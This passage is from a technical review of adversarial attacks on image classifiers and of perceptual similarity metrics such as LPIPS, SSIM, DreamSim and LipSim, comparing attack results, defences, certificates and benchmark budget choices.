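| Distance | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward passes per ImageNet image |
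|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000 | PerC-AL | 2.72 | 3.42 | 2,001 |
| | Carlini and Wagner style | 0.93 | 1.39 | 5,635 |
| | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| LPIPS | LPA, with a search over budgets | 0.0539 | 0.0579 | 1,211 |
| | Carlini and Wagner style | 0.0047 | 0.0207 | 4,950 |
| | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.0060 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |

This is a good answer to the objection that perceptual distances are too hard to optimise. On ImageNet, the new attack needed about a fifth of LPA's distance and slightly fewer passes. LPA is at a disadvantage here because it is designed for a fixed budget, not to find the smallest distance. But a minimum-distance attack can also evaluate a fixed budget, since its success rate at that budget is the share of images for which the smallest distance it finds falls within the budget.

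The method isn't the best for every distance. On ImageNet, its median L1 distance was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for a specialised attack, though that attack failed on about 6% of the images.

Rony and colleagues also found that the code for PerC-AL, the colour-based attack, computed both CIEDE2000 and its gradient incorrectly. These errors help explain PerC-AL's poor results in the table and may also affect the colour differences its designers reported.

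### SSIM as a guide for older attacks

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use SSIM to combine existing attacks, most of which have pixel budgets. At each stage, ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, alter the same image. DASH takes a weighted average of the ten results and the unaltered input, and passes it to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimising

1.3 · p(x′) + 1 − SSIM(x, x′)

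where p is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. With three stages there are only 33 weights to learn, and the attacker can reuse them on new images. Like LPA's penalty, the SSIM term discourages distortion without ruling it out.

The table shows their results against one adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. AdvAD and DiffAttack are recent attacks based on diffusion models. The second column gives the average of five tests, one on the classifier alone and four with extra defences that clean up the image first, such as JPEG compression.

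| Attack | Success, classifier alone | Success, average of five tests | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |

DASH clearly beats the two diffusion attacks, but so does Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, which minimises L2. After careful tuning by Nafi and colleagues, the older attack matched DASH on SSIM and on success against the classifier alone. On ImageNet it had the higher SSIM (0.978 against 0.965), but DASH again had the higher average success rate (97.0% against 85.0%). The main advantage of DASH is that its images still fool the classifier after the clean-up. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to the confidence term, which keeps pushing after the label has changed, while Carlini and Wagner's loss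 stops once it changes.

Chaining the stages may also give DASH a larger pixel budget. The L-infinity attacks have a budget of 7/255, which appears to be measured from the image entering each stage, so three stages could move a pixel by up to 21/255. Going from one stage to two raised the average success rate from 51.9% to 99.5% and lowered SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946.

The supplement to *DASH* reports a run that replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the objective. The attack's success hardly changed, but the average LPIPS distance rose from 0.0139 to 0.0155, even though the attack was now minimising LPIPS. This is probably because typical LPIPS distances here are about a quarter of typical 1 − SSIM values, so the LPIPS penalty is weaker unless its weight is raised. We therefore can't infer much about how visible an attack is from a perceptual term in its objective unless we also know the term's weight.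 Nafi and colleagues did not ask viewers to rate the images.

### Asking people during the attack

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaces the metric with a person. Its attack uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, which generates a batch of altered images at random, keeps the best ones and generates the next batch around them. The search only requires knowing which images are best, not by how much, so a person can select them by picking the ones that look closest to the original. The program blacks out any image the classifier still labels correctly. The attacker needs no information about the classifier beyond its labels.

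Having a person guide the search takes a lot of time. When the search could alter every pixel, the person had to pick two images out of four 180 times to produce one adversarial image. At five seconds per choice, a test on 1,000 images would take 250 hours. Salamati and colleagues reduced the work by letting the search change only three numbers, which darken the red, green and blue channels of the whole picture. The person then needed only three rounds of picking five images out of 20, but this restriction rules out most other perturbations.

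To check whether the result depends on who picks the images, they asked 20 people to choose the five closest images from up to 20 candidates for each of ten originals. On their measure, individuals were fairly consistent, differing from the group's average selection by 0.73 choices. A ranking by L1 was only somewhat further from that average, at 1.18.

Salamati and colleagues also attacked MNIST classifiers trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. Against one trained with a budget of 0.1, FGSM succeeded on 10% of images at that budget, and the human-guided search succeeded on 73.3%. The search had no L-infinity budget, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between PGD and the SSIM attack. The sample was probably small too, since every reported percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth.

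### Training a classifier against an LPIPS budget

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), also from Laidlaw and colleagues, trains a classifier on images from an LPIPS attack. It looks for classifier settings θ that minimise

E [ max L(x′, y; θ) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

and E is the average over the training images. LPA is too slow for this, so they use a faster version that raises the penalty weight from 1 to 10 during a single search and never projects the image back onto the budget.

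The hope was that training against attacks limited by LPIPS distance would also protect the classifier against attacks it had not seen. Images from different attacks that look about equally altered have similar LPIPS distances, but their pixel distances vary enormously. For example, an L-infinity limit large enough to allow shifted pixels would be too large to train with.

The tests used ImageNet-100, which has every tenth category of ImageNet. The five attacks were L-infinity, L2, changes to JPEG data, shifted pixels and changed colours. The union column counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under all five.

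| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | Shifted pixels | Union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

Both versions of PAT at least doubled the union accuracy of L2 training without training on any of the five attacks. The best version lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images compared with ordinary training, while L2 training lost 13.8. The AlexNet version was slightly more accurate than L2 training on unaltered images. L-infinity training still worked best against L-infinity attacks alone.

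Training took about five days on four graphics processors for ImageNet-100 and 12 hours on one for CIFAR-10. For a ten-step attack, PAT with the classifier's own features needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, while PGD needs 10 of each. Laidlaw and colleagues save some of that time by attacking only the images that the classifier already labels correctly.

On CIFAR-10, they also compared PAT with training on whichever of several known attacks was most effective on each image. That approach had a union accuracy of 21.4% against four attacks, while PAT reached 21.9% with the classifier's own features, in a quarter of the time. With AlexNet's features and a larger training budget, PAT reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. Manifold regularisation, a defence that does not train on adversarial images, had similar accuracy on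 unaltered images (72.1%) but a union accuracy of only 21.2%.

These gains depend heavily on the budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection step to the training attack, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the budget from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection reduced it to 4.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from training images that exceeded the stated limit.

More recent work still lists training with LPIPS among the defences against attacks that the defender doesn't know in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead uses further adversarial training to adapt a classifier to new attacks as they appear. This works only once the defender knows about an attack, whereas PAT is meant to prepare the classifier beforehand.

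PAT gives little protection against the strongest attack under its own threat model. With an LPIPS budget of 0.5, measured in AlexNet's features, LPA reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. The viewer study showed that some of these images were visibly altered. Even so, resisting five known kinds of attack is much easier than resisting every image that LPIPS allows.

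## Can the perceptual metrics themselves be fooled?

Small perturbations can fool perceptual metrics as well as classifiers. LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim compare images using the internal features of neural networks. Using them on adversarial images is partly circular, because the network that measures how different an image looks is similar in kind to the network the image fools. SSIM does not use a neural network, but an attacker can still use its gradient to fool it.

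### Distances that are too large or too small

A metric can wrongly score an image as far from its original when the image looks unchanged, or as close when it looks clearly changed.

*LipSim* (2023) gives an example of the first error. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues altered 500 photographs by an L2 distance of at most 1, which in a 224 by 224 pixel picture is a typical change of less than one brightness level. The DreamSim distance between the originals and the altered copies averaged about 0.6, as large as the distance between pictures of quite different things.

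As with pixel distances, the harm from a metric's errors depends on how the metric is used. Distances that are too small mainly hurt an attacker, whose search can end at an image that people can easily tell was altered, while distances that are too large mainly hurt a defender, whose classifier never trains on some invisible perturbations.

Either error distorts a published comparison if it affects some attacks more than others. Suppose two attacks add equally faint noise, but one also disturbs the network inside LPIPS. LPIPS gives that attack a larger distance, which makes its noise seem more visible, although viewers would see no difference between the two.

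### Reversing a metric's choice

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested many metrics on BAPPS, the dataset of human similarity judgments introduced with LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 cases in which all five viewers agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the reference, so the right answer was clear. They then perturbed the image that the metric rated as closer until its ranking of the two flipped.

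If s is the metric's distance from the reference to the attacked version and t its distance to the other version, the attack increases

(s / (s + t))²

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.25. The choice reverses when this fraction passes 0.5, which happens once s exceeds 0.3. Ghildyal and Liu used PGD with at most 30 steps and changed no pixel value by more than about 4 levels out of 255.

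The table gives the share of correct choices that the attack reversed. The last column combines the first two to show how often each measure was right both before and after the attack.

| Measure | Right before the attack | Correct choices reversed | Right and not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 60.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 37.5% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 20.4% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 10.5% |
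| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72.4% |

Under attack, LPIPS goes from the most accurate measure to the least accurate. But a metric can be both accurate and robust, since DISTS is almost as accurate as LPIPS before an attack, and attacks change fewer of its choices than of L2's.

An attack can reverse an L2 ranking only if the two versions' distances were already nearly equal, because a perturbation can't change an L2 distance by more than its own L2 length. LPIPS has no such useful limit, so a tiny perturbation can change its score a lot.

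DISTS did much worse against an attack that changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's scores. The attack reversed 67% of DISTS's correct choices, compared with 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet and 18% for SSIM. Ghildyal and Liu themselves judged how visible the perturbations were and did not show the attacked patches to new viewers. One altered pixel could well be noticeable in a 64-by-64 patch.

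The reversal rate depends on the set of images as well as the metric. On one set of larger pictures, PGD reversed 73% of LPIPS's correct choices, but only 6% of L2's and 4% of DISTS's. On a set of compressed photographs of the same size, it reversed 87% for DISTS and almost 100% for the other three metrics. The two versions of each photograph were probably closer in quality in the compressed set, which makes any ranking easier to overturn.

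Ghildyal and Liu also reversed the attack, perturbing the version less similar to the reference. LPIPS then ranked that version as closer in 59.9% of the cases it had originally ranked correctly. This error matters most for a perceptual budget, because a visibly worse image gets the better score.

### Attacks that carry over to other metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a system uses. To simulate this, Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS and tested other metrics on the resulting images. They first used stAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. After they discarded images with visible changes, 2,726 remained that reversed LPIPS's ranking. They also made a stronger set by applying 20 steps of PGD to the same images.

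| Measure | Right before the attack | Reversed by moved pixels | Reversed by moved pixels and PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 77% | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 77% | 4% | 26% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 85% | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 89% | 6% | 33% |
| PIM-1 | 91% | 31% | 39% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 91% | 4% | 13% |

On average, the learned metrics were more accurate than the older ones but easier to fool with these images. PIM-1, which learned from neighbouring video frames, was among the most accurate and the easiest to fool. ST-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS that Ghildyal and Liu had designed to tolerate small shifts, was highly accurate and had few of its choices reversed. But its advantage depends on the attacker not knowing the metric. When Ghildyal and Liu attacked ST-LPIPS directly on another set of patches, PGD reversed 82% of its correct choices, about as many as for ordinary LPIPS (85%).

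Attacks also transferred much less well on larger images. Those that fooled LPIPS at 256 by 256 pixels reversed at most 11.4% of any other metric's correct choices.

### Can LPIPS compare different kinds of attack?

Researchers often want to compare attacks with different kinds of budget, such as PGD with an L-infinity budget and an attack limited by Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. The two budgets have no common unit, so a perceptual metric seems like a natural way to compare the attacks. Bezirganyan tested LPIPS for this purpose in 2023 for appliedAI, a German AI organisation.

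The test compares adversarial images with what Bezirganyan calls fake adversaries. He made each fake by adding the perturbation computed for one photograph to a different photograph. The noise is similar but not tailored to the new image, so it rarely fools the classifier. With PGD at a budget of 0.05, the classifier mislabelled 99% of the adversarial images and 7.2% of the fakes. If LPIPS measured only how visible the noise is, both groups should have about the same distances from their originals.

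When LPIPS used VGG, the same kind of network as the classifier under attack, it scored the adversarial images as farther away than the fakes, and the gap between the two sets of scores was 0.181. With AlexNet, the gap shrank to 0.005, so the effect of PGD hardly carried over. But the Wasserstein attacks also shifted the scores with AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Bezirganyan concluded that LPIPS can't fairly compare these attacks with others, and that studies with people are still necessary.

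The result for VGG is convincing, but the one for Wasserstein attacks is weaker. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness already in the picture, so its changes tend to follow the picture's edges. On another photograph, the same changes don't match the edges and may be easier to see. Bezirganyan acknowledges that a fake may be more visible than the real adversarial image. He also found that adversarial images with low LPIPS distances were almost indistinguishable from their originals, while those with high distances had very noticeable perturbations. In those examples, LPIPS seems to have ranked the images correctly.

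It is sensible to base the metric on a different network from the classifier, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in some experiments. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because attacks can transfer between networks.

In recent papers, image-similarity metrics still disagree about adversarial images. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack at the same strength. SSIM is about 0.96 for both, but the LPIPS distances are about 0.24 and 0.38. JPEG compression gets lower LPIPS distances than the attack, even though it leaves significant visible flaws. LPIPS may overstate how visible the adversarial noise is, or SSIM may understate it, and the paper can't determine which because it didn't test human viewers. *T-MLA* (2025), an attack on image compression networks, finds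 that LPIPS and peak signal-to-noise ratio diverge for nearly identical images, and attributes this to deep metrics being sensitive to microscopic noise.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* uses nine quality measures, and one reason it gives is that the metrics themselves could be attacked. Using several measures helps most when they agree. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), for instance, one attack scores best on all seven full-reference metrics. A flaw in a single network is unlikely to explain that result, although three of the seven metrics use deep features and could share a weakness.

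### Training the metric on adversarial images

The most direct fix is to train the metric as one would train a robust classifier. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) does this for LPIPS. During training, PGD perturbs one of the two distorted patches to make the metric's prediction of the human choice as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts only the channel weights so that the metric predicts the choice correctly despite the perturbation. The AlexNet features, the source of the weakness, stay fixed.

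In their own tests on BAPPS, this slightly reduced agreement with viewers when there was no attack but modestly improved it under attack. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion, agreement fell from 69.8% to 69.2% without an attack. When PGD perturbed one patch with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it rose from 59.9% to 62.4%.

The metrics look much less robust under stronger attacks. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) retested LPIPS and R-LPIPS at the same budget with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They also tested a new training method, described below, on LPIPS and their own metric, BiRQA.

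| Metric | BAPPS, no attack | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 74.2% | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| R-LPIPS | 72.8% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| LPIPS with anchored training | 73.6% | 52.0% | 45.9% |
| BiRQA with anchored training | 78.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |

R-LPIPS keeps more than twice as many correct choices as LPIPS under AutoAttack, but it is still less accurate than random guessing. The PGD attack in the original tests was probably too weak to expose this.

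Gushchin and colleagues explain that quality scores are harder to protect than labels because a faint perturbation leaves a photograph's correct label unchanged but may slightly lower its quality, and nobody has rated the attacked version. Anchored training avoids the need for a new rating by leaving some images in each training batch unaltered as anchors. It penalises the metric if an attacked image scores outside the range set by the anchors with the nearest ratings. Suppose an image is rated 6.0 and the nearest anchors score 5.8 and 6.2. If the attack raises the image's score to 7.0, the penalty depends on the 0.8 by which it exceeds the upper anchor's score.

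With this method, training LPIPS took 339 minutes instead of 46, and its rank correlation with viewers' ratings on another set of distorted pictures fell from 0.893 to 0.860. AutoAttack still reduced that correlation to 0.532, far above the 0.239 of ordinary LPIPS. The researchers prove a bound on the metric's error, but they assume that the penalty is already small for the attacked images in the batch, so the proof guarantees nothing about new images or stronger attacks.

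Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit how far an attack could change an image. The attack almost always fooled classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained against LPIPS attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the LPA attack cut the better classifier's accuracy from 9.8% to 0.2%. But the same budget can allow larger changes under R-LPIPS, because it gives much smaller distances than LPIPS to images perturbed to fool LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the resulting perturbations as invisible but did not test this with viewers.

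### A metric with certificates

Training on attacks offers no guarantee against the next attack. LipSim, from the same team, does offer one. It replaces DreamSim's three networks with a single network f whose output can't change faster than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

for every perturbation δ, with both lengths measured in L2. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. The designers built each layer to have this property, trained the network to imitate DreamSim's lists of features, and then adjusted it to the human choices in NIGHTS.

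LipSim scales each list to length 1 and uses the same cosine distance as DreamSim. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1 can therefore change any distance by at most 0.1. For a choice between two versions x₀ and x₁ of a reference x, the guarantee is more precise. The choice can't reverse if the perturbation of the reference is smaller than

R = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.20, and the lists for x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, R is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. No attack within an L2 distance of 0.2 can change the answer.

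*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, points out that a known limit on the rate of change is not enough, because the certificates must also be large enough to be useful. LipSim's certificates are small. Its most robust version agreed with viewers on 82.9% of the NIGHTS choices, but its answers were both correct and certified for 66.4% at an L2 distance of 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. Even the largest of these distances is a typical change of only about a quarter of a brightness level in a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

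LipSim's measured robustness extends to attacks much larger than its certificates cover. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the reference images with an L2 budget of 2, which reduced DreamSim's agreement with viewers from 96.2% to 0.9% and LipSim's from 85.6% to 72.2%. This robustness comes with a loss of more than 10 percentage points of agreement on unattacked images.

### Metrics from robust CLIP models

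Croce and colleagues avoided most of that price by making the network robust before using it as a metric. They took CLIP models and trained them further on ImageNet photographs perturbed within an L-infinity budget of 4/255. One method, TeCoA, teaches the model to match each perturbed photograph with the name of its category. The other, FARE, uses no labels and minimises

‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖²

for the worst perturbation δ, where g₀ is the original CLIP network and g the new one. It keeps the features of an attacked image close to those that CLIP originally gave the clean image.

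Croce and colleagues then tested these models alongside the earlier repairs. They attacked the reference image, which affects both distances at once, with perturbations of up to 4/255 in L-infinity or 3 in L2. The robust CLIP model in the table uses TeCoA.

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L-infinity | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L-infinity | BAPPS, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
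| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| Robust CLIP, adjusted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

LipSim and R-LPIPS have identical results for BAPPS under attack, so one pair may be a copying error.

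Robust CLIP also agrees with viewers more often than ordinary CLIP without an attack (92.3% against 87.2% on NIGHTS). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images, and it did so when the researchers used the same models to classify photographs. They suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people, which would help a similarity metric.

The robustness is largely confined to NIGHTS. On BAPPS, every metric in the table falls below 30% under attack. The distorted patches often differ only slightly, so a small shift in the features is probably enough to reverse their ranking. BAPPS is the more relevant test for judging whether a perturbation is visible, because its blur and noise are closer to what an attack does to a picture.

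Robust CLIP is more convincing as a content filter. Croce and colleagues built a filter that labels a picture as safe or pornographic by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. They perturbed pornographic pictures, within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so that the metric would rate them as similar to safe ones. The attacker knew the metric but not the collection. With ordinary CLIP, the filter caught 91.6% of the pornographic pictures before the attack and 4.2% after it. With a robust CLIP model trained with FARE, it caught 92.2% before and 75.0% after. After the attack, it caught 26.2% with LipSim and 35.2% with R-LPIPS.

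### The return of the pixel distance

All these repairs define robustness with the pixel distances that perceptual metrics were meant to replace. R-LPIPS, BiRQA and robust CLIP train against L-infinity perturbations, and LipSim's certificates hold under L2. The designers have to decide which changes should leave the score nearly the same, and they can't use the metric they are repairing to do it.

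A small pixel budget is easier to defend here than as a general measure of similarity, because it only has to pick out some of the changes that people don't see. Few viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed an L-infinity change of 4/255, so most people would accept that such images look the same. But a metric that is robust within this budget may still be fooled by shifted pixels or changed colours.

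Larger perturbation budgets can cause the opposite error. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider it a success that R-LPIPS assigns very small distances to images with an L-infinity perturbation of 0.05 (almost 13 levels out of 255). They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but many viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed changes of 8 levels. A metric that learns to assign small distances to perturbations of this size may also do so for noise that people can see.

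## Why do most robustness studies still use pixel distances?

Most robustness studies still use pixel distances because an Lp budget is precise, takes little computation to enforce and is the same for every classifier, and because years of attacks, software and published results depend on it. Researchers now commonly use perceptual metrics to describe adversarial images, but seldom to limit attacks or to train or certify defences.

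### What researchers have adopted

The table sorts the measures by use. PASS and Perceptual Image Diff seem to be rare, judging by the measures that recent papers list, but this is not based on a count.

| Use | Common | Occasional | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing finished images | Lp norms, peak signal-to-noise ratio, SSIM, LPIPS | DISTS, CIEDE2000, UQI | PASS, Perceptual Image Diff |
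| Limiting attacks | L-infinity, L2 | LPIPS, SSIM, CIEDE2000 | PASS, Perceptual Image Diff |
| Training or certifying defences | L-infinity, L2 | LPIPS, for training | PASS, Perceptual Image Diff |

Liu and colleagues, who built A2SM, wrote in 2024 that most related work describes perturbations with Lp norms, peak signal-to-noise ratio or SSIM. Newer papers often add more metrics. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, from October 2026, reports nine. Six, including peak signal-to-noise ratio, MS-SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, compare the altered image with its original. Two score the altered image alone, and the ninth, FID, compares whole collections of images. One reason for using so many, besides the attacks on metrics described earlier, is that individual metrics can give conflicting results on adversarial images.

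The paper limits the attack with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, not with any of the nine scores. Its method for making the images look better also uses a pixel distance, by penalizing the largest pixel change. Adding this penalty to a standard momentum attack lowers the LPIPS distance by 31% and raises MS-SSIM by 3%.

Another October 2026 paper, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), has a similar design. It studied attacks with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes but lets an attacker concentrate them in a few glaring pixels. To address this weakness, Shirian and colleagues added a second pixel distance by capping the change to each pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, classifier and image set, caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of the attacks' success and cut the median largest change by 80%. Some capped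 images also had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances. They say this shows only that the measured distortion is lower, not what people can detect.

For defences, the clearest evidence comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) to track which defences really work. The project's package page lists three kinds of test, described there as the most studied in the literature: L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. None of the three uses a perceptual budget. In 2020, the team wrote on the RobustBench website that it planned to add sets of perturbations beyond Lp norms, but the additions on the package page are further corruptions.

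A separate benchmark, OODRobustBench, does use LPIPS. It tests classifiers on kinds of change they were not trained to resist, and its six unforeseen threat models include PPGD and LPA, the two LPIPS attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues. The others are an attack that changes colours, one that moves pixels, and attacks with L-infinity and L2 budgets.

### The alternatives proposed in 2018

The lack of adoption is not for want of suggestions. After showing that a small Lp distance does not guarantee similarity, Sharif and colleagues went through the possible replacements:

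- a separate threshold for every image;
- SSIM, or the smallest transformation that aligns two images;
- Perceptual Image Diff and UQI, which they described as untried on adversarial images;
- three existing measures of how much a perturbation disturbs an image's frequencies, edges or gradients;
- several measures together.

They recommended none of these without reservation. They warned that Perceptual Image Diff and UQI might exclude images that look like the original and admit images that don't. Their worked examples of both failures concern SSIM, so their warning about the other two metrics was reasonable but not demonstrated. Separate thresholds would have to be set automatically, or a person would have to judge every image. They advised researchers to run studies with human viewers as well as compute known metrics until someone found a better measure.

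The warning may have discouraged people from trying Perceptual Image Diff, but none of the papers discussed here says so. The practical obstacles, such as its lack of a useful gradient, are a more likely explanation.

### One budget for everyone

A leaderboard can only rank classifiers that were tested under the same conditions, and fixed pixel-distance budgets provide those conditions. RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues write that norm budgets make comparisons across attacks and classifiers reproducible.

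A fixed budget makes progress easy to measure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the classifier from Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy. The best entry on the 2020 website kept 65.87%, and the best on the package page, from 2024, keeps 73.71%. Exact budgets also make small differences easy to spot. The 2020 leaderboard marks several entries whose creators used 7.9/255 instead of 8/255, a difference of a tenth of a brightness level.

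The test has to be reliable as well as uniform. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous ones failed on. In the tests by Hameed and György, the defence called feature scattering kept 59.6% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, but the 2020 leaderboard lists it at 36.64% for the same budget. Testing with a weak attack can therefore overstate a defence's accuracy by 23 percentage points even under the most studied budget, so results under a new budget deserve little trust until many people have tried to break them. Croce and colleagues exclude some types of classifier, such as those that make random choices, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

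Still, a shared budget doesn't have to be a pixel distance. A leaderboard could fix one version of LPIPS, one image size and one maximum distance. Laidlaw and colleagues already measured every classifier's LPIPS budget with the same AlexNet features. Enforcing such a budget is harder, because two ways of bringing an image back within it can give very different accuracies.

A shared pixel budget also doesn't make all attacks equally visible, as the viewer studies described earlier showed. The L-infinity budget ensures only that two classifiers faced the same permitted set of pixel changes.

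### Why certificates favour Lp norms

An attack can show that a classifier is weak, but not that it is strong. If an attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images, accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that limit. A certificate proves that no allowed attack can fool the classifier on a given image, so if 35 of the images have certificates, the accuracy is at least 35%.

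Lp norms make such proofs much easier, as the four-pixel ramp (100, 110, 120, 130) can show. Suppose a very simple classifier calls a patch a ramp whenever this score is positive:

s = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ + 50

For the original, s is 50. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each pixel can lower the score by at most ε, so

s ≥ 50 − 4ε

and no perturbation with ε below 12.5 can change the label. Under an L2 budget, the greatest possible loss is ε times the length of the weight list (1, −1, −1, 1), which is 2, so the label is safe below 25. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many perturbations.

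Interval bound propagation extends this to neural networks. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and uses those ranges as the input to the next layer. The method certifies the image if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists it among the approaches that can scale to larger models.

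If the pixel budget is replaced with a minimum SSIM of 0.9, an attacker can brighten the whole ramp by 68 levels, as an earlier section showed. A range that includes every allowed image must therefore extend at least 68 levels, and the easy proof fails because 50 − 4 × 68 is far below zero. The label is still safe, because brightening all four pixels equally leaves s unchanged and, by the SSIM formula, no allowed image lowers s by more than about 23.4. However, proving this requires a separate calculation for this patch, and the proof works only because the classifier is so simple.

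LPIPS is worse, because a second neural network determines which images the budget allows. A proof would have to follow both networks at once. Exact solvers run into a related difficulty. According to Serban and colleagues, researchers extended a solver called Reluplex to L1 and L-infinity by expressing absolute values with the operation that the network's own units use:

|a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0)

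LPIPS squares and divides its features, so it doesn't fit this scheme directly.

Certificates under a perceptual distance are possible in principle. Suppose a classifier takes the same features φ(x) that the metric compares, and the correct label's score leads by w·φ(x) + b, where w is a list of weights. If the lead is 3 and w has length 6, every image within a feature distance of 3/6 = 0.5 gets the same label. This is as easy to prove as the L2 version, but it may protect against very little. The attacks on DreamSim showed that an invisible perturbation can move a network's features a long way, which may put the image beyond 0.5, where the certificate no longer applies. LipSim's certificates hold against small pixel changes, but they protect the metric's choice between two images rather than a classifier's label, and they are stated in L2 distance.

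Certificates may keep researchers using Lp norms, but this is an inference from the mathematics. They don't explain why the RobustBench leaderboard uses these norms, since it ranks all entries, including certified classifiers, by their accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues say that certificates often significantly underestimate robustness. A proof under an Lp norm also doesn't cover changes outside the budget, and Serban and colleagues note that attackers have used such changes to bypass certified defences.

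### Thresholds without an agreed meaning

An LPIPS distance of 0.5 or a PASS score of 0.95 has no accepted interpretation. Researchers are also wary of such numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that most quality metrics come from work on particular distortions, such as blur and blockiness from compression or signal fading in wireless transmission. Adversarial perturbations often look quite different.

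Pixel thresholds aren't much better in this respect. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, which chose them so that an image's correct label should stay the same. That is a weaker requirement than invisibility, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that viewers often notice changes of 8/255.

Researchers agree on 8/255 as a limit on pixel changes, but not on how visible a change of that size is. A shared limit is enough for a leaderboard, where everyone only needs to use the same number. It doesn't show that an attack is imperceptible, and neither would a perceptual metric with an arbitrary threshold.

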